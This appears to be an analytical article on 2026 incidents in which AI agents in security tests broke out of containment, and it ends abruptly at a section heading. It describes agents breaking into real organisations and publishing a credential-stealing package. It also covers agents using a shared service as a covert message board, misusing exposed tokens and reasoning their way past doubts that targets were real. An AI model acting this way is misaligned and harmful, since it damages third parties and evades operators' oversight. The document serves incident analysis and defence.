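# Hard permission boundaries and instructed restraint in AI agent circumvention incidents

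## What an agent can do, what it may do and what it is told

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which turn the text it produces into actions such as running commands, changing files, making web requests and querying databases. Software companies use agents to write and deploy code, and the labs that build the models test them on tasks that include breaking into computers. In 2025 and 2026, several agents went beyond what their operators had authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its security tests had escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, also during testing.

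Operators can limit an agent in two ways. A hard boundary is a limit that software or infrastructure outside the model enforces, whatever the model decides. Examples include a firewall rule and a password that opens only one database. Instructed restraint is a limit stated in words, which holds only if the model follows it. It matters which one failed, because repairing a firewall won't make a model follow an instruction it disregarded. A single incident can involve both, so telling them apart takes some care.

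### How an agent gets its access and its instructions

A language model on its own only writes text. The software around it, the harness, supplies a list of tools and the format for using them. When the model writes a request in that format, such as a request to run a command, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it.

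What a request can achieve depends on the credentials and network connections used to make it. OpenAI describes one arrangement in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Each agent ran in a container, a computing environment with its own files and processes, and could have access to a command shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. The company controlled the network boundary separately from the container, with rules that varied by task. Agents fetched software packages through an internal service instead of contacting public registries, and many used a shared credential to do so. Some tasks also let agents read web pages through a cache governed by central rules.

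An agent's access is everything it can technically do with the tools, credentials and network paths it can reach, which is often more than its list of tools suggests. A credential carries every right its issuer attached to it, even those the task doesn't need. A permitted service's own connections can also create an indirect path, which is a route through that service to a forbidden system. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had no direct connection to the internet, but OpenAI later concluded that this restriction was insufficient as long as agents could reach and exploit shared services that had wider network access.

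An agent receives its instructions as text. The operator, the person or company that runs the agent, usually writes a system prompt with standing rules and a task prompt for the job at hand. The model reads both alongside the files it opens and the web pages it fetches. Training makes the model likely to follow the operator's text, and the wording affects how likely. OpenAI's system prompt for Codex, its coding agent, includes sentences that encourage the model to stay within bounds. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments in which it replaced the light, generic prompt of its research tests with the Codex system prompt and harness. The models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure could then fall to under one per cent of its earlier level. Because the prompt and the harness changed together, the experiments do not show how much of the drop came from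 the wording.

### Why laboratories set agents to hacking with safeguards off

Many of the recorded incidents come from security tests, whose design explains much about what happened. In a common format, the capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a string of text, the flag, on another machine, and the participant proves a break-in by retrieving it. Anthropic began running such tests in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges called Cybench, and has since added harder ones. The Hugging Face incident happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can discover and exploit weaknesses in software.

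Deployed products come with classifiers, separate systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Both companies switched off their production classifiers for these hacking tests, because leaving them on would reveal little about the model itself, and a laboratory needs to know what the model can do without classifiers to decide how strong they must be. Anthropic also ran the tests without its usual monitoring for misuse. It kept the models' safety training, and it distinguishes the models it tested from the "helpful-only" versions that laboratories sometimes use. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who previously worked at Meta, calls such testing "totally normal" in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* and says the field has done it for years.

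An agent in a hacking test is therefore assigned to break into something, while some of the controls that would surround it in a product are deliberately left out. Safety then depends largely on the isolated environment, or sandbox, which is supposed to cut the agent off from all systems and networks except for listed connections. Anthropic accepts that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained.

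### Access, scope and instruction as three sets

An agent's access, *A*, is the set of actions it can take. Its scope, *S*, is the set of actions the operator thinks the task calls for and allows, whether or not anything enforces it. The operator's instructions leave open a third set, *I*. Overreach is any action in *A* but outside *S*. An operator can prevent it with hard boundaries that shrink *A* towards *S*, or by writing instructions that make *I* match *S* and relying on the model to follow them.

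For example, a company might keep two copies of its customer database, a staging copy for tests and a live copy called production. The operator gives a coding agent a command shell, the code repository and a database credential, and asks it to repair a script that changes the layout of a table. The system prompt includes the instruction "Do not touch production."

Running the repaired script against staging is within the agent's access, scope and instructions. Deleting a production table is outside its scope and instructions, but within its access if the credential happens to open both databases. The operator might gladly let the agent read the production error logs, but the sentence in the prompt forbids more than the operator intended and rules this out. No operator would authorise copying the staging data to an outside website, yet the sentence does not mention it. Restarting the staging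 server may be part of the job even though the agent lacks the rights to do it. Being blocked in this way is not overreach, but it can lead to overreach. OpenAI found that its models probed and exploited their surroundings during training particularly often when the expected tools or internet access were missing.

Access also depends on the agent's capability. An unknown flaw in the database server does not widen an agent's access unless the agent can find it. *A* may therefore grow when the operator switches to a more capable model, even if nobody changes a setting.

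### Three kinds of overreach

Suppose the coding agent has deleted the production table. There are at least three stories of how that became possible.

In one case, the operator requested a credential for staging only, but an administrator mistakenly gave it rights over both databases. This is a misconfigured boundary, a hard boundary that the operator thinks is in force but that is absent or open. The agent needed no special skill to cross it and may not have noticed that a boundary was intended.

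In another case, the credential was correct and the server refused the agent's request. The agent then exploited a flaw in the server to give itself more permissions. This is a defeated boundary, a working limit that the agent gets past by exploiting a vulnerability.

The operator may instead have known that the credential gave access to production and relied on the sentence in the prompt, perhaps because issuing a narrower credential was a nuisance. In that case the deletion was an instruction breach, because the instructions forbade it although the settings permitted it. No technical control failed, since none was in place to prevent the deletion.

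Four questions sort a case:

1. Did the operator authorise the action? If so, there was no overreach, however bad the result.
2. Did the operator believe that a hard boundary ruled the action out, and was that boundary really in force? A limit that existed only in the operator's belief is a misconfigured boundary.
3. If the boundary was in force, did the agent exploit a vulnerability to get past it? Then it is a defeated boundary.
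4. Did the settings, as they actually stood, permit the action while an instruction forbade it? Then it is an instruction breach.

Configuration files and network logs show what was in force. Evidence of what the operator believed has to come from documents and testimony, and the operator may have reasons to remember it favourably.

These questions are better asked about single actions than whole incidents, because one label for several actions can hide the differences between them. OpenAI reports that in the months before the Hugging Face intrusion, agents used their shared credential to leave each other messages in the package service, without exploiting a vulnerability. It also reports that during the intrusion, an agent exploited flaws in the same kind of service to get past network controls that had just blocked it.

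Some actions fit two categories. If the administrator's mistake opened production and the operator had also used the prompt to tell the agent to leave production alone, the operator had a misconfigured boundary and the agent committed an instruction breach. Cases involving found credentials are also hard to classify. Suppose the agent's own credential works only on staging, but the agent finds an administrator's password in a repository file and uses it to enter production. The agent bypassed no access control. The operator believed the agent had no way into production, and the forgotten file made this false, so the case counts as a misconfigured boundary, whether or not the agent was wrong to use someone else's password.

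Some cases fit none of the three categories. When a model copied staging data to an outside website, nothing prevented it from doing so, nobody had believed that anything would, and no instruction mentioned it. The operator had left a limit unwritten, and whether the model should have inferred it is a question about the model's judgement.

### Descriptions and prohibitions

Operators state limits either as facts about the environment ("You have no internet access") or as prohibitions ("Do not use the internet"). The wording makes little visible difference as long as the hard boundary holds, because an agent that tries to connect gets an error either way.

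An agent may be told that it has no internet access without being told not to use the internet. If the connection is open by mistake, that agent has a false description of its environment and no rule against going online. When it sends a request and a real server answers, it has to reconcile the answer with what the operator said. The operator may have been wrong, or the server may be part of the simulation, in which case the operator's statement is still true and attacking the server is part of the exercise. A model trained to trust its operator has some reason to prefer the second explanation.

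The prohibition still applies despite the mistake, because it does not depend on the state of the network. It covers the case where a connection works, so a model that follows instructions has a reason to stop as soon as it finds one.

In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed, what Claude was told did not match what it could do. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and had set no limits on where to look for the flag, but a misconfiguration left the internet open. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. In one run, the model reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself again that everything was staged. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. The company made this judgement afterwards and reports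 no rerun with a changed prompt. The false description also doesn't explain every run. In four others, a model recognised that its target was a real company, but this did not make it stop.

If the operator has given only a description and no instruction, the agent cannot, strictly speaking, breach an instruction. Anthropic, which has an interest in the conclusion, considers its incidents closer to a failure of harness and operations than of model alignment. That is fair for the early part of each run, but harder to defend for the steps a model took after it had recognised that a target was real.

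A prohibition works only if the model follows it and recognises the cases it covers. An agent told "Do not use the internet" may not know whether fetching a package through an internal service counts, and one told "Do not touch production" may not be able to tell production from staging. Listing the systems by name leaves less to interpretation. An operator can also combine a description of the environment with an instruction, by stating that there should be no internet connection and telling the agent to stop and report if it finds one.

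### Older roots in computer security and law

Computer security has had terms for much of this since at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for mechanisms that control what programs and users can do. Under least privilege, every program and user should work with the smallest set of rights the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. For the coding agent, that means a credential that opens only staging. Under complete mediation, the system should check authority at every access to every object, and designers should be skeptical of relying on the remembered result of an earlier check. Here, the database server would check authority on every query, whichever route the query took.

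Two of the less famous principles fit the recent incidents even better. One is to start from no access and grant permissions case by case. A mistake then usually denies someone access, and that person complains. If a scheme instead allows everything except listed exclusions, a mistake usually lets something through, and nobody notices in normal use, so a misconfigured boundary can stay open for months. The other principle is to keep shared mechanisms to a minimum, because each is a potential path for information between its users. OpenAI's package service was one such mechanism. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents the company had meant to isolate from one another could exchange messages there with only the minimal permissions for installing packages.

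Saltzer and Schroeder also used the term "prescript" for a rule that a person must follow before gaining access, which gives someone a chance to judge whether the access is needed. Today's confirmation gates serve the same purpose by holding an agent's action until somebody approves it.

A program can stay within its permissions and still do damage when those permissions come from more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, a compiler (a program that translates source code) had permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write debugging output to that file. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found them sufficient, and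 let it overwrite the records.

Every check had worked as designed. According to Hardy, the trouble was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and no way to specify which applied to which file. One mechanism determined where it wrote, and another authorised the writing. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, so a user who wants output somewhere has to hand over his own right to write there. An agent is in a similar position. Its credential comes from the operator, but it works out what to do with that credential from text, some of which the operator never saw. Unlike the compiler, it can read a sentence that forbids an action and comply, and instructed restraint depends entirely on that ability.

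In *Van Buren v. United States* (No. 19-783), the US Supreme Court considered the difference between having access to data and having permission to use it for a particular purpose. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used valid credentials to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database in exchange for money, which he knew was against department policy. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. The Court sided with him, six to three. Barrett (2021) wrote for the majority that liability depends on "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or an area within it. On this reading, a person violates the Act by taking a file from a folder he has no access to, but not by taking one from a folder he may open, even if his purpose is forbidden.

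Van Buren's search has the same structure as an instruction breach, because the gate was up and he broke a rule. Defeating a boundary is like forcing a gate that is down. A misconfigured boundary, a gate that its owner wrongly believed was down, fits less neatly, and the ruling only partly helps. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, notes that the Court left open in a footnote whether only technical limits count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too. Kerr, a law professor who had urged the Court to look to technical limits, leans towards a test based on authentication and separates real barriers from mere "speed bumps".

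The ruling interprets a criminal statute about people, and it does not make a breach of instructions harmless; Barrett herself notes that the sergeant "plainly flouted" his department's policy. But one of her arguments also applies to agents. She objected that on the Government's reading, guilt would depend on whether an employer had worded a policy as a limit on access or on use. Instructed restraint always depends on wording in this way. A court can refuse to let guilt depend on wording, but an operator who has set no hard boundary has only the wording of its instructions to rely on.

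### Is every escape only a badly built sandbox?

Some security specialists see little use in these distinctions. They argue that if an agent escapes, somebody built its containment badly, and the model's conduct is beside the point. In *The follow-up to the Hugging Face breach is a disclosure from Anthropic*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and says that long-established fundamentals still decide the outcome. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Saxe thought OpenAI should have found a way to cut its test environment off from the rest of the world, though he acknowledged not knowing the details of the set-up.

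The objection must be true in one sense, since any unauthorised action that succeeded was one that nothing stopped. It also gives the right advice for a misconfigured boundary, because closing the open path prevents the incident whatever the model is like.

The explanation that the sandbox was badly built is weaker when the agent's job includes production. Suppose the operator wants the coding agent to make only approved changes to the live database. The agent's credential then has to give it access to production. Finer permissions can narrow the gap between what the agent can do and what it may do, for example by allowing changes to a table while blocking its deletion, but permission to make changes usually allows the wrong ones too. Van Buren's department could hardly have kept a sergeant out of the licence-plate database. Some limits have to be set through instructions or somebody's approval,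 and calling this a badly built sandbox amounts to saying that the agent should not have had the job, which will sometimes be correct.

A boundary that an agent defeats is "badly built" only in a looser sense. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the agent, which then got through by exploiting flaws in the package service. Testing the network before the run would find an open path, but would be a poor way to find an unknown flaw. Arguably, a sound design would not have depended so much on one shared service. OpenAI now similarly says that operators should assume no single control is fully robust, and should build several that work independently.

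The objection also leaves out what the models did once the way was open. All three models Anthropic reported on had an open path, but one ended its attack when it concluded that its target was real, while another recognised the same thing and continued. An open path can therefore lead to different outcomes. The runs do not support a ranking of the models because, as Anthropic points out, the scenarios differed and nobody had set the runs up as an experiment.

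More direct evidence counts against Woodward's version, in which the agent simply did as asked. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, including the agents' reasoning, and describe agents that joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. The investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they call often unreliable, so the finding is stronger evidence that this happened than of how often it happened. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly told Scientific American that breaking into a different firm was plainly not an acceptable way to solve the problem.

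Closing open paths is still the first step. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents grow more capable. This forecast may be too pessimistic, but it is consistent with the point that a more skilled agent can reach more under the same settings.

### Three questions for a control

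Operators can choose among least privilege, isolation, confirmation gates, monitoring of the agent's actions and reasoning, and the model's own restraint. After an incident, a claim that one of these would have helped can be tested once we know whether the control was in place, which step it would have blocked, and what route would have remained open to the agent.

Codex's "auto-review" mode was off during the Hugging Face incident, so it was not a control that failed. In this mode, a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs tested from the incident. This result supports switching the mode on, but it doesn't show how the mode performs during an attack.

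To find the step a control would have blocked, an investigator has to list the events of the incident in order. The coding agent reads its task, sees the script fail, connects to production and deletes the table. A credential limited to staging would block the connection. A confirmation gate on destructive commands would block the deletion, provided the person approving the command understands it. An alert triggered by the deletion would come too late to prevent it but might shorten the outage.

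Even if an agent has only a staging credential, the administrator's password may still be in the repository. If the password is removed, the agent may still be allowed to submit code that a deployment system runs against production using the system's own permissions. Narrowing the agent's credential does not close this indirect path.

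## Test environments that were believed closed and were open

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 began with a misconfigured boundary. Irregular, a company that builds security tests and helps Anthropic run them, had supplied test environments that both companies believed had no internet connection. The environments were connected, and three Claude models working in them entered the systems of three real organisations.

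### What the two companies believed

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, but does not explain what each side had understood. It says neither company knew about the misconfiguration until late July. Each may have assumed that the other was blocking the traffic, or a setting they had agreed on may have failed. Irregular was still doing its own investigation when Anthropic published. Anthropic's own prompts, however, gave the false description of the environment, and none of them listed the systems in scope.

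Each environment was open in a different way. Opus 4.7's container had a direct internet connection. Mythos 5 came across credentials during its exercise that gave it internet access. The third model, an internal research model that Anthropic has not named, reached the internet through the machines it had been assigned to attack, which had their own connections. A tester who only tried to load a web page from each agent's container would have noticed the first opening and probably missed the other two. Anthropic acknowledged a month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had largely been relying on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

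Leaving the test environment took no great skill, but the models still had to break into the organisations' systems. They used basic techniques against weak passwords and against services that required no password. Where an organisation had access controls, however weak, the model defeated a boundary belonging to someone who had never agreed to a test. The break-ins were not accidents, even though the operator's misconfigured boundary allowed the models to get that far.

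Anthropic found the incidents by searching 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Six runs had ended in a break-in. Opus 4.7 carried out four, all against the same organisation, and the other two models carried out one each. These figures do not give a rate of misbehaviour, because Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had an open connection. The search also missed a set of transcripts. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a seventh run, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked another outside party. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents, counting the four Opus 4.7 runs as one, and no others of similar severity.

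### What the models wrote and what they believed

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. The company based this on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. By September, Anthropic (2026) said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and partly to recklessness, a readiness to keep working on the task even when this could do harm. Its July description of the incidents as mainly operational failures no longer represents its full view.

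Two methods produced most of the new evidence. In the first, researchers cut off a transcript at a chosen point and asked the model a question, such as whether its target was real. In the second, called resampling, they changed something the model had just read, let it continue from there many times, and counted how often it still took the harmful step. Both methods have weaknesses. The wording of a question affected the answers, and in longer replays another Claude model had to invent the outside systems' responses. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the results, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

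### Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the name. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name, whose web application was on the public internet. Over about 150 more actions, it downloaded the users' email addresses, read their data and chat histories, and deleted an account. The July post had not mentioned the deletion. The attack ended when the application stopped responding.

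This model wrote that the website and its 433 users were real, not simulated. When researchers interrupted the transcript to ask, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised to access the system. Its usual explanation was that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. On average, it gave this a probability of 47 per cent, and gave 25 per cent to the possibility that the company it was attacking had nothing to do with the exercise.

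The evidence for the supposed arrangement was weak. The site shared a name with the target, and the model could reach it from the exercise network. In replays of key moments, Opus 4.7's reasoning questioned ownership or permission only 1.5 per cent of the time. Yet when researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it had no such permission.

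Resampling also indicates that Opus 4.7 had already identified the target as real but lacked a clear statement of what it was allowed to attack. With the transcript unchanged, the model acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of replays. Adding a registration record showing that the company was several years old barely changed the rate (67 per cent). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 per cent, nearly all of it reading rather than changing anything, and a note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

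The model also found accounts on the site with names like "ctf@example.com", which may have added to its confusion. Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created them. If so, one run's intrusion may have made the site look more like an exercise to the next run.

### Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into a run of almost 1,900. It had read in a document in the fictional environment that someone at the target company regularly installed a certain Python package, but no package of that name existed on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The model decided to publish one containing hidden code that collects credentials and wait for the target to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the designers intended this solution but thinks it plausible that they did. If so, the model had some reason to expect the exercise to include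 a stand-in for PyPI.

PyPI required an account, and getting one took the model more than a thousand actions. It looked for an email address, then for a phone number, then for money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for the number. It eventually published three versions of the package. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out.

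Early on, at action 81, the model wrote that the registry's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but in the next step it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. According to the July account, this was because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates, which were genuine, and because it treated the date on the systems, 2026, as proof of staging. When the vendors' scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted actors.

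To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised real systems from the responses it received, researchers showed each response to a fresh copy of the model, without the context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the responses came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this of 1 per cent. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question unprompted. But that difference does not explain the whole gap, because the original model attributed 72 per cent of the responses to the simulation.

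The model's answers also changed during the run. Shortly after it committed to the package, it acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of answers that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 it did so in about 15 per cent, although nothing had happened in between to make the internet look less real. This pattern would arise if committing to the package changed how the model interpreted later evidence.

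One experiment repeatedly replayed the model's run from the point where it committed to acting. With stronger signs that the target was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent. The model stopped uploading the package by its original route only when an explicit line stated that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22 per cent of replays.

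Whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote remains unresolved. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, these tools produced descriptions of a real environment. Their descriptions are sometimes false, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Making the model more willing to say that the target might be real did not make it more careful. This is the most important finding for operators, and it does not depend on the tools' results.

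### The research model that tested the internet

The research model worked on its assigned target as intended until the environment automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours, before the model had finished. While looking for the machine, the model found the internet and spent roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) working out whether the internet was real.

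The model wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet. A well-known public storage site seemed to be missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast, which pointed to a replica, but the model also found a certificate that matched the genuine one exactly. A separate copy of the model, shown the same observations one at a time, took 66 per cent of them as signs of a real system, compared with 31 per cent for the original. In replays of this stretch, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 per cent of the time.

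The model then scanned the addresses around its lost target and assumed the machines there were other competitors' targets in the exercise. Anthropic reported in the July post that it scanned roughly 9,000 systems. The model broke into one company's systems, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. Eventually it recognised that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped.

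In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. The September replays make it look more like luck, because the model started from the same point and backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of them. Anthropic notes that a small chance of stopping can still add up if each decision is independent of the last. A model with a 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions would then stop within a hundred actions about 43 per cent of the time, but it might never stop if its decisions are correlated.

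However, the model's behavior changed with cues about whether the situation was real. It never backed off when researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

### The early Opus 4.6 that tried to give up

The January incident began when an early version of Opus 4.6 broke its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort with the command provided, but a fault in the harness kept the command from working. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run.

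In between, it explored its surroundings and found the same route to the internet that the research model later used. It entered a third party's machine, found a password in a file there and used it to gain administrator rights. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to access and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

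The model's reasoning never described the environment as simulated, although the prompt had. It assumed the machines were part of the exercise and never questioned whether it had permission to attack them. In about 1 per cent of its reasoning passages, all at one point in the run, it considered that they might belong to somebody unrelated. Although the model entered an organisation's system, Anthropic's preliminary assessment is that this case is less worrying than the others, mainly because of the attempts to stop.

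### How a false description distorts judgement

A model told "this is a simulation" can explain almost anything it sees as part of the simulation. Security tests often include realistic details, so a realistic website is weak evidence that the environment is real. Bayes' rule can quantify this, since each new observation multiplies the odds that the environment is real by how many times more likely that observation is in a real environment than in a simulation.

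Suppose an agent begins with a 1 per cent suspicion that it is on the real internet and then meets ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds double ten times, from 99 to 1 against to about 10 to 1 in favour, so the agent should be about 91 per cent sure that the internet is real. A second agent trusts the operator equally and starts with the same suspicion, but expects a simulation to be so lifelike that each sign is only 1.1 times as likely on the real internet. After the same ten signs, it should be less than 3 per cent sure.

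Training may push a model towards the second kind of reading. Anthropic suspects that because many of Claude's training environments are simulations, its models tend to conclude that they are in one when they are uncertain. In a small share of training runs, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake, which it was. The same reasoning does damage when the website is real, and an operator who tells the model that everything is simulated encourages it to reason this way.

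The description also makes a mistake seem less serious. If nothing is real, nobody gets hurt, and an agent has little reason to investigate further. Even a small doubt should outweigh this, because attacking a stranger's systems would do far more harm than solving a test exercise would do good. When researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, it answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 per cent instead of stopping. Across the cases in which the model had admitted some chance of harm and then had to justify continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or did less 7 per cent of the time.

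This explanation fits Mythos 5 and the research model, but it fits the two Opus models poorly because neither relied on the idea of a simulation. Their prompts also lacked a list of systems in scope, and both models assumed they were allowed to target any system they could reach. Anthropic has since asked its testing partners to correct both defects by stating the permitted targets and phrasing limits as prohibitions instead of descriptions.

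### Should a careful agent have checked?

The false description of the environment matters, but a careful agent would have checked it. Once online, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and Anthropic calls the model's assessment negligent as well as biased. Searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number should have prompted some doubt about what sort of exercise this was.

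The research model checked at length whether its target was real, and it still broke into a company. More checking of the same kind would not obviously have helped, because the model misjudged the results. In replays where every sign clearly showed that the systems were real, it read the evidence correctly and left them alone, but it always continued searching for other targets that might be simulated.

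Opus 4.7 needed to check whether anyone had given it permission, a question it could answer once someone asked. Checking whether the target was real would not have helped. It also seems fairer to expect an agent to check for permission, because the internet can be hard to tell from a good imitation, but an agent can always compare a target with the ones its task names. If the task does not name the target and nobody has confirmed it, the agent should leave it alone, whether or not it looks real.

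Such a rule works better when the model has just read it. Researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to include a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 per cent of the time when three of its own steps followed the reminder. These runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so an instruction given at the start would have been very far back in the transcript.

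An agent that decides not to continue also needs a way to say so. No person took part in these runs, so the models had nobody to ask, and when the early Opus 4.6 tried to abort, the command failed. Anthropic tested how a working exit would have affected the research model by adding an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. From the point where its target had disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. From the later point where it had found something else to do and was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40 per cent of the time.

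The reply is right that three of the four models neglected a check they could have made, but it gives the operator too much credit. The task was impossible and had no working exit, which left the models with few good options, and the prompt had steered them away from the correct explanation.

### The same model with the internet switched on

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, helps show how much the false description contributed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

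In the main case, the model submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) groups the case with the Hugging Face intrusion and one involving Meta's Muse Spark model, which exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls. In the main case, however, nobody had wrongly believed that an open connection was closed.

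In the package incident, one explicit line was enough to keep Mythos 5 from uploading to the real PyPI. But AISI's follow-up, according to Kumari, found that the model often continued its attack after being told repeatedly that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The two experiments used different tasks and different points in a run, which may explain the different results. In replays from one point in the GitHub transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, so much of the behaviour seems particular to this model. AISI also found that Mythos 5 often treated real targets as simulated in its reasoning, and it evidently did not need a false statement about internet access to do so.

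## The Hugging Face intrusion, a technical boundary attacked and broken

The agents in Anthropic's tests mostly went through connections that somebody had left open. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke through working network controls while being tested on ExploitGym, and entered Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The steps towards the break-in had begun two months earlier, however, and several of them required no vulnerability.

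Two investigations reconstructed the intrusion. OpenAI followed it through the computer systems, while Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt concentrated on the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

In the days after 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the servers that process datasets. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running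 without its usual classifiers. The split alone doesn't show how likely each model was to join, because that also depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI had launched.

### Blocked tasks and notes in May

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, which made the task impossible. OpenAI had not intended this. The agent kept looking for a solution. One of the few systems it could reach was the package service, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory that OpenAI ran internally. The agent eventually tried to make this service fetch outside material, but this attempt failed.

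Four days later, an agent in another training run was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that another agent might have it and left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the notes worked as a message board. The agents wrote the notes using their shared package credential.

The service did not isolate its users from each other, and Wijk and colleagues understand that its makers did not design it to. The board therefore came from a misconfigured boundary, since OpenAI intended the isolation but did not put it in place. OpenAI mentions no instruction against contacting other agents, so there is no good reason to also call the board an instruction breach.

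Agents soon used the board to get past a boundary that did exist. By 26 May, they had exploited a flaw in the package service to reach the internet, partly using information from other agents' notes.

On the same day, agents in an unrelated research project went online through the web cache, a permitted route. They found six Hugging Face user tokens (strings that work like passwords) that their owners had exposed publicly, and used them to create a Hugging Face repository and set up a small relay there for further web requests. If OpenAI believed that the cache's central rules kept agents from writing to strangers' accounts, this was another misconfigured boundary. OpenAI has no evidence linking the episode to the July intrusion, but agents were using other people's Hugging Face credentials more than six weeks before the intrusion, and one had already done so on 13 May while looking for the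 protein file.

### Administrator rights and an incomplete repair

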